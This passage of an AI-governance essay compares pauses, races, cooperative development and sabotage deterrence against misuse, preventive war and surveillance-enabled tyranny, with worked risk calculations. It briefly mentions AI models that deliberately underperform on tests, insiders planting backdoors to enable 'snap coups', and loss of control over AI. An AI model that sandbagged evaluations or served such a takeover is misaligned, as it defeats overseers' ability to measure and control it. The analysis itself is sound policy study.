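The danger would also change during a pause. People would keep learning how to misuse existing models, and cheaper computers would let more of them run those models privately. But defenders would have time to catch up. Governments could improve vaccines, masks and DNA screening against a threat that was no longer getting more sophisticated, and navies could find better ways to hide their submarines. Fearon makes a similar point about conventional weapons, where defenders would benefit from time to build and adjust. If governments used a pause this way, it might lower the risk without a superintelligence.

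It would have been safer to pause before models could give useful help with dangerous biology. Judging by the companies' findings, it may be too late for that, because a pause now would leave existing models in use and downloaded copies in circulation. The practical choice is how well to guard current models while deciding when to build more capable ones. MIRI's proposed moratorium would allow narrow AI for biology and medicine, but some of these tools could also help attackers, so governments would still need to control who could use the most dangerous ones.

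### Evidence that would show the direction

Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether AI raises or lowers these risks. If the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%, the chance of seeing none in ten years would fall only from about 97% to about 94%. Researchers therefore have to measure the steps that lead to catastrophes or prevent them.

In biology, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial every year or so with new models, using about 400 people in each group and adding separate groups for people with some scientific training. They would also need to track how long it takes to detect a new disease and protect most of the population, since a faster attacker matters less if the defence is faster too. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. If AI helped them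 meet that target and deliver the vaccines widely, while novices in the trials did no better than before, AI would probably be lowering biological risk overall. If success rates in the trials doubled or tripled while vaccines still took a year, it would be raising that risk.

For nuclear weapons, the most useful experiment would give experienced officials the same simulated crises with and without AI advice. The simulations should include deadlines, false alarms and deliberate attempts to mislead the model, because how models behave in calm conditions is a poor guide to how they behave in a crisis. If officials with AI advice caught more false alarms and escalated less, that would be evidence that the advice helps.

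What governments do with their nuclear weapons matters as much as the experiments. Plans to launch on warning, wider authority to fire, or AI in early-warning systems without an independent check would be signs that the risk was rising, even if every nuclear power had promised to keep a human in control. Agreements that gave leaders more time to decide would be a sign that it was falling.

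## Whether AI strategies could cause a great-power war

A government could see a reason for war if it expected a rival's AI to leave it much weaker soon, even if it didn't believe that AI could destroy its nuclear weapons. Political scientists call an attack meant to stop such a shift a preventive war, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an enemy that seems about to strike. A race to advanced AI could provoke a preventive war by threatening to change the balance of power quickly. Sabotage deterrence depends on the threat of attack, and a worldwide halt would need some way to stop countries that broke it.

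### Why a state might attack first

War destroys lives and wealth, so rivals usually do better with a deal that reflects who would probably win. James Fearon explained in 1995 why they may fail to reach one even when both know this. If one side is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms, because nobody will be able to enforce them later.

In an invented example, a state has a 40% chance of winning a war today, and a rival's AI project will soon cut that to 10%. The war itself would cause the state losses equal to 20% of the stakes, so fighting now is worth 20% of the stakes (40 − 20). If the state waits, it can expect a settlement that reflects its weaker position, worth about 10%. It therefore does better by fighting now, even though it will probably lose.

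If the rival would also lose 20% from war, it can expect 40% from fighting now (60 − 20). A peaceful split of 30% to the state and 70% to the rival would leave each with more than war would. But the state knows that the rival could demand a new split once the AI is finished.

In this example, the state attacks because it would lose 30 points by waiting and only 20 by going to war. It would prefer to wait if war meant losing more than 30 points. It would also wait if it saw less than a two-thirds chance that AI would shift the balance, because its expected loss from waiting would then be below 20 points. Inspections that proved the rival had stopped its project would remove the reason to attack.

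### Racing for a decisive lead

Supporters of strategic advantage want the United States to build superintelligence first because they expect it to overpower any military that lacks it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this belief makes the race self-defeating. If leaders in Beijing share it, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and have good reason to stop it before it succeeds. This argument relies on the same main assumption as the case for racing, so someone who dismisses the warning because they doubt that superintelligence would give a decisive lead also has much less reason to race.

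An all-out attack on the United States would invite nuclear retaliation, so Katzke and Futerman think a rival might try a limited one. It could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope Washington would keep the war small. In the example, an operation with a 50% chance of preserving the balance of power would save the attacker 15 points on average. If nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as losing everything at stake, the operation would make sense to the attacker if the chance of causing such a war were below 15%. Few leaders would knowingly run a risk that large, but they might persuade themselves that the risk was much smaller.

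According to Katzke and Futerman, a state can race without a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and the state has no need to race against them.
- It hides the project. This would be difficult, because rivals can monitor electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals think they might win. That requires a close race, in which nobody can spare time for safety.

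The last point is hard for supporters of racing to answer. Aschenbrenner, for example, wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could use some of that time to make AI safe. But a longer lead also gives a rival a stronger reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues note that his plan seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war.

A rival could also steal the technology. If China can copy American models, it can keep up without fighting, but then the United States gains little by racing. Preventing theft would probably mean moving the project to a few heavily guarded sites, which would make a single attack more damaging. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three of a five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out the most capable states. For now, theft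 looks much more attractive than war.

Evidence on the likelihood of war is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the race to powerful AI in which states regularly ended up in direct military conflict after they fell behind. The outcomes of such games depend heavily on the rules and the players, so they show that leaders could reason their way into war but not how often they would.

RAND has studied the question more directly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make a preventive attack more or less likely. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), considers three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than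 to stop a rival from gaining one.

A variation on the example suggests why. Suppose a state that already has AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war now but will have only a 50% chance once its rival catches up. It would lose 40 points by waiting but only 20 by going to war, and perhaps fewer because its AI would help it fight. It has also seen what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. Winning the race might therefore bring a new temptation to attack. One reassuring precedent is that the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly.

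### Whether fear of disaster stops a race

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing could persuade both countries to hold back. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. They call this a trust dilemma because each country wants both to hold back and only needs enough confidence that the other will.

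The result depends on whether a state does better by racing alone than if both sides hold back. In one illustration from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, a state gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both hold back. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off holding back than both racing. The danger of provoking an attack is one reason to think a state wouldn't do better by racing alone.

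The danger of losing control of AI may be less of a deterrent. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race that has already begun, in which an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone equally. Waiting doesn't protect a state in this model, because its rival's AI could cause the same catastrophe. The harm therefore cancels out when the state decides whether to wait, and a larger harm would give it no more reason to do so.

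Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in a model for RAND. They found that, before a race starts, restraint can be stable if the expected harm from uncontrolled AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible and suggest that an agreement is much easier to reach early. Tan's result also doesn't extend to threats that would hurt only the state that races, such as a missile strike on it, because that harm doesn't cancel out.

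### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using threats of this kind to keep the peace. States would spy on each other's AI projects and answer any bid for dominance with escalating attacks, starting with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and possibly ending with missile strikes on data centres. They would explain in advance what would provoke them, and would build data centres far from cities to limit deaths. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that without such restraint, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

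An important flaw in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that sabotage deterrence would require a government to attack first, based on evidence from spies about research that might be harmless. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack it could hardly fail to notice.

A government might also struggle to decide when to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a single advance may not give a decisive lead, and that dominance may require being many steps ahead. If so, a government that waits for clear proof may act too late, but acting early may start a war over an advance that would not have been decisive.

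The attack also has to work. A strike could shut down a data centre almost at once, but developers might keep copies of the model elsewhere or spread training over many sites. Rendall and colleagues point to disagreement about whether cyberattacks would be enough. If they weren't, the attacking government would have to back down or bomb the territory of a nuclear power.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the idea that great powers should threaten to attack each other and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes other ways to discourage an attack. A state can harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival a better alternative to attacking, such as openness about its work or a share of the technology. He warns that threats of retaliation are weak against sabotage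 and cyberattacks because the victim may not know who was responsible.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI more resilient and putting avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. Resilience conflicts with sabotage deterrence, which works only if data centres stay easy to disable. It makes an attack less useful and so less likely, but it also weakens the deterrent against reckless projects. People who worry more about war than about an uncontrolled superintelligence should therefore favour stronger defences, while those with the opposite priority have some reason to keep data centres vulnerable.

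A multi-state version of sabotage deterrence is meant to avoid this choice. A group of countries would hold remote off-switches for the world's largest computing sites, and votes from a minority of members would be enough to use them. Switching off chips would be far less likely to start a war than bombing them.

The voting rule greatly affects the risk of a mistaken shutdown. Suppose there are five members, and each has a 5% chance a year of wrongly deciding that a project is dangerous. The chance of a mistaken shutdown each year would be about 23% if any member could act alone, but about 2% if two had to agree. Requiring two votes would help less if the members relied on the same faulty intelligence. The United States and China would also have to let other countries switch off their best computers, and neither seems likely to accept that without a serious scare.

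### Enforcing a halt

A halt that everyone could verify would remove the motive for preventive war, because no state would expect to fall behind, but violations could still lead to war. In his 2023 *Time* essay, Yudkowsky called for airstrikes on rogue data centres and wrote that nuclear-armed countries should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large AI training runs. His position is consistent with his expectation that superintelligence would kill everyone, but few governments share his certainty.

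MIRI's draft agreement is more gradual. Members would normally try measures such as sanctions first, but as a last resort they could sabotage a dangerous project, seize its chips or destroy its facilities. They would also agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression. That promise might prevent some retaliation, but countries outside the agreement wouldn't have made it, and a member that had secretly broken the main agreement might well break the promise too.

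Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that the danger of a great-power war depends on which country breaks the rules. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but decided against it. If the United States and China both supported a halt, enforcing it against smaller countries might cause wars, but probably not between the two of them. If one of them cheated, the other would face the choice in the example, possibly with very little time to decide.

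How much time a country has to respond to a violation depends on how far development has gone when the halt begins. Tan warns that inspections slow a race but can leave an unstable final stage, in which a state may break out and try to finish first. If a halt left both countries six months from superintelligence and one violated it, the other would have less than six months to discover the violation and respond. An earlier halt would leave more time for diplomacy. Tan suggests that sharing the benefits of AGI would also help, because a state would then gain less by finishing first.

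Specialists disagree about whether inspections would work. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI and have little connection to the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control suits AI badly. Military and civilian AI are often almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as separate hardware.

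Both views could be right, since a giant training run is much easier to spot than a piece of military software. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Inspectors would then have many more sites to check, and governments would have more suspected violations to respond to. So the risk of war from enforcing a halt probably grows the longer the halt lasts.

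### Taiwan and the supply of chips

China claims Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips, as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. China's claim is much older than modern AI, so AI would add to an existing danger.

Restrictions on chip sales may increase that danger. If China can't buy the best chips from Taiwan, it loses less than the United States does when a war stops production. In the example, the state attacks only if it would lose less than 30 points from war, so anything that reduces its losses makes an attack more likely. Selling more chips to China would give it more to lose from a war but also help it catch up. The United States has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing.

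Timing also affects how useful an attack would be. Destroying Taiwan's factories would stop the supply of new chips but leave existing data centres running. It could delay the leading country by years early in the race but make almost no difference in the last few months. The factories are therefore most tempting targets while superintelligence still seems distant, when leaders are least likely to believe in it. As other countries build their own factories, the chance to slow a rival this way will shrink, which might encourage a government already considering an attack to act sooner.

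Under sabotage deterrence, a government might think it safer to strike Taiwan than American soil. That could be a disastrous mistake if the United States decided to defend the island. A halt would require inspectors in Taiwan's factories, and China would object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a country. Negotiators would have to arrange inspections without settling the island's status.

### Reasons to expect peace

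Leaders may not believe that AI will give anyone a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues think many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, though they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that earlier general-purpose technologies rarely gave one country sudden military dominance.

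This protection could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) takes RAND's research to mean that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He describes the resulting dilemma for people who advise governments, since warning leaders about powerful AI could increase the danger, but saying nothing would leave them unprepared. Silence no longer seems possible now that the US president himself says that whoever wins AI wins.

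Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open AI race might be safer. She points to the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. Her argument assumes that governments could see one another's test results and use of computing power. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

A race gives states strong reasons to keep this information secret, as Kreps partly accepts. Better information can also have opposite effects. It can prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding, but it could make a preventive war more likely if it confirmed that a rival was about to pull far ahead. In the preventive-war example, both sides know exactly how the balance will change, and the weaker one attacks because of that knowledge.

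Nuclear deterrence provides a stronger reason for optimism. If Fearon is right that even a superintelligence couldn't reliably disarm a nuclear power, a nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI can still protect itself from conquest, so it has less to lose by waiting and would risk destruction if it attacked. Unlike disbelief in superintelligence, this reason for restraint could hold even if AI advances rapidly. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so mistaken fears could still lead to an attack.

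### The US–China dialogue

After a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

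The incident channel could help prevent a war that neither side wanted. If a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could keep Beijing from retaliating. But Beijing would have to believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack would probably give the same one. Records that outside experts could check would make the channel more useful.

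The announced arrangements don't limit either country's AI or allow inspections, so neither country can use them to prove that it is holding back. The two countries could still use the dialogue to negotiate limits and inspections. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with safety research, because neither country gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons. Sharing methods for controlling AI could make an accident less likely in both countries, though officials would have to withhold any that also made the systems more capable.

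## Choosing between strategies when every risk is counted

A strategy can do well against one danger and badly against the rest. Three published comparisons of whole AI strategies consider war and tyranny as well as loss of control, but none includes a yearly rate for dangers unrelated to AI.

### What the published comparisons count

Convergence Analysis compares a moratorium, strategic advantage and cooperative development. Its first priority is to avoid extinction and futures dominated by suffering, its second is to avoid permanent authoritarian rule, and its third is to avoid any unnecessary lock-in, even of good values. It rates each strategy under different assumptions about how hard AI is to align and how many years remain before AI can do any job a person could do remotely. Cooperative development does best when such AI is more than 20 years away or alignment is easy. Strategic advantage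 does better when less than five years remain and alignment isn't too hard. A moratorium does best if alignment is very hard or such AI is extremely close.

The ratings assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. Someone who thinks strategic advantage would probably cause a war has to adjust for that separately. Convergence Analysis counts the lost benefits of AI as a drawback of a moratorium, but not the pandemics or nuclear wars that might happen while it lasts. One of the plans it discusses would last 20 years. On Ord's figures, the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI in that time is about 1.9%. That is too small to make the faster strategies better than a moratorium if alignment is very hard, but it could matter if the strategies are otherwise closely matched.

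It does consider how easily people can change course, which a simple total of risks would miss. Governments that start with cooperation can still switch to a moratorium or a race. A race is hard to leave because it destroys trust, and ending a moratorium risks the explosive advance that Bostrom lists among the harms of a pause.

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, rates nine strategies on their feasibility and on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. The paper doesn't rate the strategies on other dangers, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or a nuclear war over something other than AI. The ratings are colours from red to green, so they can't show whether a small rise in the risk of war outweighs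 a large fall in the risk of takeover.

MIRI's four criteria include misuse, but only misuse of AI. MIRI thinks light regulation might carry slightly less risk of war and tyranny than an American national project, because the race would be quieter and power less concentrated. It doesn't give probabilities, but doing so would hardly affect its ranking, since it expects superintelligent systems to end up in power even if the United States wins the race.

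Some people would reject this way of choosing between AI strategies. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, a survey of positions in the field, includes a "prioritarian" view that other existential risks are more certain, pressing or actionable than AI and should come first. The forecasts for nuclear war and pandemics don't support the claim that these risks are more certain. The claim that they are more actionable is easier to defend, because people can install air filters against pandemics now, while alignment is still unsolved.

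### Surveillance and lasting tyranny

Lasting tyranny is awkward to add to the total because some protections against extinction could bring it about. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

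- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He uses "devastation" to mean the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

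Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A biological weapon could be much harder to make and still destroy civilization. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could produce a pathogen that would kill billions, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years, because a single success anywhere would be enough. If one person in a million wanted to do this and had the means, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide, and a police system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

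Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. If the number required is equally likely to fall in any of five ranges, each ten times the size of the last, then halving the number of attackers takes it below the number required in only about 6% of cases.

Bostrom therefore considers much stronger policing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It could also expose a hidden AI project, since officers could see whatever the researchers typed.

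The same tags would expose a protest movement. Past tyrannies have ended through revolts, coups, defeat in war or the death of a ruler. A world government with this system would have no foreign enemies and could arrest rebels before they acted. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a well-meaning government could do great harm. He thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

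Governments might prefer to wait until they clearly need such a surveillance system, but Bostrom argues that it would take years to build and they might get only hours or days of warning. Governments could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". To make abuse harder, they could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used it, and show each official only the information they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but almost anyone who wanted to build a surveillance system could say the same, and a later government could change who has to agree.

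Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance, and one is harder to reach because his definition of devastation includes disasters humanity could recover from, such as the death of 15% of its people. Permanent tyranny, however, is by definition an existential catastrophe. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance this century of a devastating disaster that only total surveillance would prevent, and a 5% chance that the surveillance would lead to permanent tyranny. Surveillance looks worthwhile on those odds alone. But if humanity never recovered from one in ten such disasters, surveillance would remove one percentage point of existential risk and add five, though it might still save more than a billion lives.

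Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. This doubt matters for Bostrom's argument because Bostrom says the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely to be true.

Domestic surveillance would also do little to prevent war. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its citizens, so a government with more control over its people might be more dangerous to its neighbours. Preventing war would take an institution that could settle disputes between states. He sees a race to superintelligence as a similar problem, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and falling behind a less careful rival.

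Monitoring a limited number of organizations seems a better trade-off for now than monitoring 8 billion people. Bostrom suggests checking the staff of certain laboratories, tracking dangerous materials, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA so that nobody needs their own machine. For AI, inspectors could watch large data centres and the factories that make advanced chips.

Monitoring of AI that starts narrow may have to widen as dangerous training runs come to need fewer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that such a run needs 100,000 chips today, and that better methods and hardware halve the number every two years. After ten years it would need about 3,100 chips, which would still fill a data centre. After thirty years it would need three, and enforcing a ban could require the global police state that Barnett fears. MIRI would slow this by restricting the publication of better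 algorithms and steering key researchers towards safer work, but that would also give governments power over what scientists may publish. The risk that a moratorium leads to tyranny therefore probably grows the longer it lasts.

### How the five strategies compare

The ratings in the table below are rough judgements. "Time" means exposure to the background risk while the strategy runs, and "misuse" means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The table leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, which depends mainly on how much safety work each strategy allows.

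| Strategy | Time | War | Misuse | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | High | Medium | Low | Medium, rising with length |
| Strategic advantage | Low | High | Low if security holds | High |
| Cooperative development | Low to medium | Low if inspections work | Medium | Low to medium |
| Defensive acceleration | Low | Low to medium | High | Low |
| Sabotage deterrence | Unclear | High | Medium | Medium |

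**Moratorium.** Of the strategies, a long halt leaves the most time for other existential risks to occur, and enforcing it against a great power could start a war. It limits misuse by preventing stronger models, though copies of existing ones would remain. MIRI thinks the risk of tyranny would be fairly low if many countries built the off switch together, and higher if one country had already gained a decisive lead before the halt. That seems right for relations between countries, but a government that joined in good faith could still use the new monitoring equipment against its opponents at home.

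**Strategic advantage.** The winner of a race could threaten or attack every other AI programme until it stopped, and could also police dangerous biology everywhere. Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower could in theory provide the protection a vulnerable world needs. But everyone else would then depend on the people who control its AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides every political and military authority. An engineer or a hacker might prepare one by planting a backdoor. The paper cites Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who think a single person might have millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power. Elections would not protect against this if officials could no longer remove that person.

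A more limited goal might be safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a project could aim for one strategic capability and never build superintelligence. This would lower the risk of losing control, but not necessarily the risk of tyranny. It considers, for example, AI so persuasive that its owner could prevail without violence. A government with that power could avoid a war abroad, but it could also keep its own voters from ever objecting. The leading country would also struggle to tell how far ahead it was, since models may deliberately do badly on tests.

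**Cooperative development** takes less time than a long moratorium and gives rivals less reason to attack, provided they can check on one another. Several developers would hold powerful models, which makes theft and misuse more likely but makes it harder for any one developer to dominate. The members might still act as a cartel and shut other countries out. The strategy also depends on its members staying patient. If alignment took twenty years and they were willing to wait only five, they could agree to launch too early and lose control of AI.

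**Defensive acceleration.** Better vaccines and air filters would lower the background rate without giving any central authority much more power. The strategy's weakness is misuse, because powerful AI would spread widely while the defences were still reaching people. Bostrom supports developing protective technology first, but says it can't solve the problem if defending against some weapon remains much harder than causing destruction with it. Governments could pursue better vaccines and filters alongside any of the four strategies.

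**Sabotage deterrence** has no planned end, so nobody can say how long it would last. States would keep one another from dominating but would have no agreed way to launch a safe system, so the other risks would go on accumulating. MIRI points out that countries might still build highly capable AI for economic reasons and lose control of it. The balance between states also wouldn't stop a government from using permitted AI against its own people. MIRI suggests that agreements could make the standoff safer and cites the START nuclear treaties and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Those precedents are mixed, since Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty and New START has expired.

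### A worked comparison

Ratings such as "high" and "medium" can't show which strategy is safest overall. This example compares two strategies using invented numbers. A cooperative path leads to advanced AI in 5 years, with a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe and a 0.5% risk of existential war. A 30-year moratorium lowers the AI risk to 2% but carries a 1% risk of existential war and a 2% risk of permanent tyranny. If all goes well, safe AI then ends the background risk.

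With a background rate of *r* a year, the chances of avoiding every catastrophe are:

- Cooperative path: 0.90 × 0.995 × (1 − *r*)^5
- Moratorium: 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98 × (1 − *r*)^30

| Background rate | Total risk, cooperative path | Total risk, moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| 0.24% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.5% | 12.7% | 18.2% |

The moratorium is safer at Ord's rate of about 0.09%, and much safer at the superforecasters' rate of about 0.001%. The two strategies are equally safe at about 0.24%. Ord's figures give a rate of 0.23% if AI makes engineered pandemics five times as likely, so someone who expected an increase of that size would see little difference in safety between the strategies.

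The ranking also depends on the other inputs. The next table shows how changing each one separately affects the background rate above which the cooperative path becomes safer.

| Change | Rate above which cooperation is safer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24% |
| Cooperative path has 7% AI risk | 0.11% |
| Cooperative path has 20% AI risk | 0.71% |
| Moratorium has 5% lock-in risk | 0.12% |
| Moratorium has 5% war risk | 0.07% |
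| Safe AI ends only half of the background risk | 0.48% |

If the moratorium carried an 8% lock-in risk, cooperation would be safer at any background rate. Treating tyranny as less bad than extinction makes little difference. Counting the original 2% lock-in risk as half as bad moves the dividing line from 0.24% to 0.28%.

The war figures are high, since the moratorium's 1% is ten times Ord's estimate for nuclear war over the whole century, and most great-power wars would presumably leave survivors who could rebuild. Removing the war risk from both strategies moves the line only to 0.26%, because the two war figures are so close. A survivable war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and this calculation wouldn't count those deaths against a strategy that made such a war more likely.

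The example also assumes that each strategy works as planned. Suppose the moratorium might collapse after ten years, and states would then rush to launch AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe and the same 1% war risk. At a background rate of 0.1%, the cooperative path is safer if the chance of collapse is above about 23%. But if cooperation had a 10% chance of turning into a race with a 25% AI risk and a 3% war risk, the moratorium would be safer even with up to a 35% chance of collapse. Estimates of whether an agreement would hold may therefore matter more than estimates of the risk from asteroids or natural pandemics.

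Comparing only 5-year and 30-year waits also leaves out better options. If the AI risk falls at a steady proportional rate from 10% in year 5 to 2% in year 30, it is about 5.3% in year 15. Suppose the war and lock-in risks rise evenly over the same period, reaching 0.7% and 0.8% in year 15. With a background risk of 0.24% a year, the total risk is then about 10% for a 15-year wait, compared with 11.5% for either a 5-year or a 30-year wait.

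### Measures that help under several strategies

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the ranking, so governments have reason to look for measures that help whichever strategy they follow. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) did something similar for Europe, identifying twenty policy options that perform well in all five of its scenarios for the future of AI and rating each for urgency and difficulty. The method is useful, but CFG's aim is to strengthen Europe's position. A policy could pass its test by making European AI more competitive, yet raise total risk by speeding up a race. The measures below therefore have to lower total risk.

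#### Verification

A moratorium and cooperative development both need ways to check what other countries are doing. Sabotage deterrence would benefit too, because states that could inspect one another's projects would be less likely to attack harmless research. MIRI wants governments to start building the equipment and institutions for these checks early, because the work could take years and chips will be harder to track once more countries make them.

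Verification is much less useful to a country that seeks strategic advantage. Such a country would want to inspect its rivals but not let them inspect its own project, and proof that it was far ahead might provoke an attack. Checks on the most dangerous projects could help defensive acceleration, but its supporters would object if inspectors began to watch ordinary developers. So verification clearly helps under three of the strategies. To avoid adding to the risk of tyranny, it should cover large computing sites but not people's private computers, and more than one party should control the records.

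Inspectors will also make mistakes. If they checked 1,000 data centres a year and wrongly suspected 1% of them, they would accuse ten innocent operators every year. Each accusation could cause a crisis unless the governments had a quick way to resolve it.

#### Crisis hotlines

A hotline is cheap and could prevent an accidental war under any of the five strategies. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline would be most useful under strategic advantage and sabotage deterrence, where governments would be looking for signs of an attack. It would matter less under defensive acceleration, though an AI system that got out of control could cause an international crisis under any strategy.

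A hotline can't help if the other side doesn't answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A hotline also wouldn't stop a preventive war, which doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. In the worked example, a hotline that prevented a tenth of the existential wars would lower the moratorium's total risk by about 0.1 percentage points, as much as a year of background risk at Ord's rate. That benefit would justify a hotline, which needs only a telephone line and some trained staff.

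#### Safeguards against misuse

Filters on AI models and screening of DNA orders would help under every strategy, because models that can assist an attacker already exist. These safeguards may be most valuable during a long moratorium, when those models could stay in use for decades. Under strategic advantage, secrecy would keep the strongest models from most criminals, but older models would still need safeguards.

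Defensive acceleration creates a conflict, since a filter that stops an attacker from asking about a virus may also stop someone designing a vaccine. Companies could give verified researchers wider access, but somebody would then decide who counts as a researcher, and Buterin wants to avoid that sort of central control. DNA screening raises fewer problems because it affects only people who order dangerous sequences. None of these safeguards would make a superintelligence obey its owners, so they cannot replace alignment research.

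#### Security at AI companies

Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of their nine strategies, but a larger American lead over China looks less valuable under strategies that try to preserve a balance of power. Better security also adds to that lead by preventing China from stealing American models, so it could make a rival more fearful. Under sabotage deterrence, it would also make spying harder when governments relied on spies to help them decide whether to attack.

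Even so, weak security is a serious danger under every strategy. A stolen model could reach terrorists, and a thief could remove its filters. A moratorium would be hard to enforce if copies of the most advanced models were already circulating. Companies also need protection from their own staff, since an employee who can plant a backdoor might be able to carry out a coup. Governments could reduce the danger that stronger security poses to stability by pairing it with inspections that let rivals confirm what a project is doing without being able to copy it.
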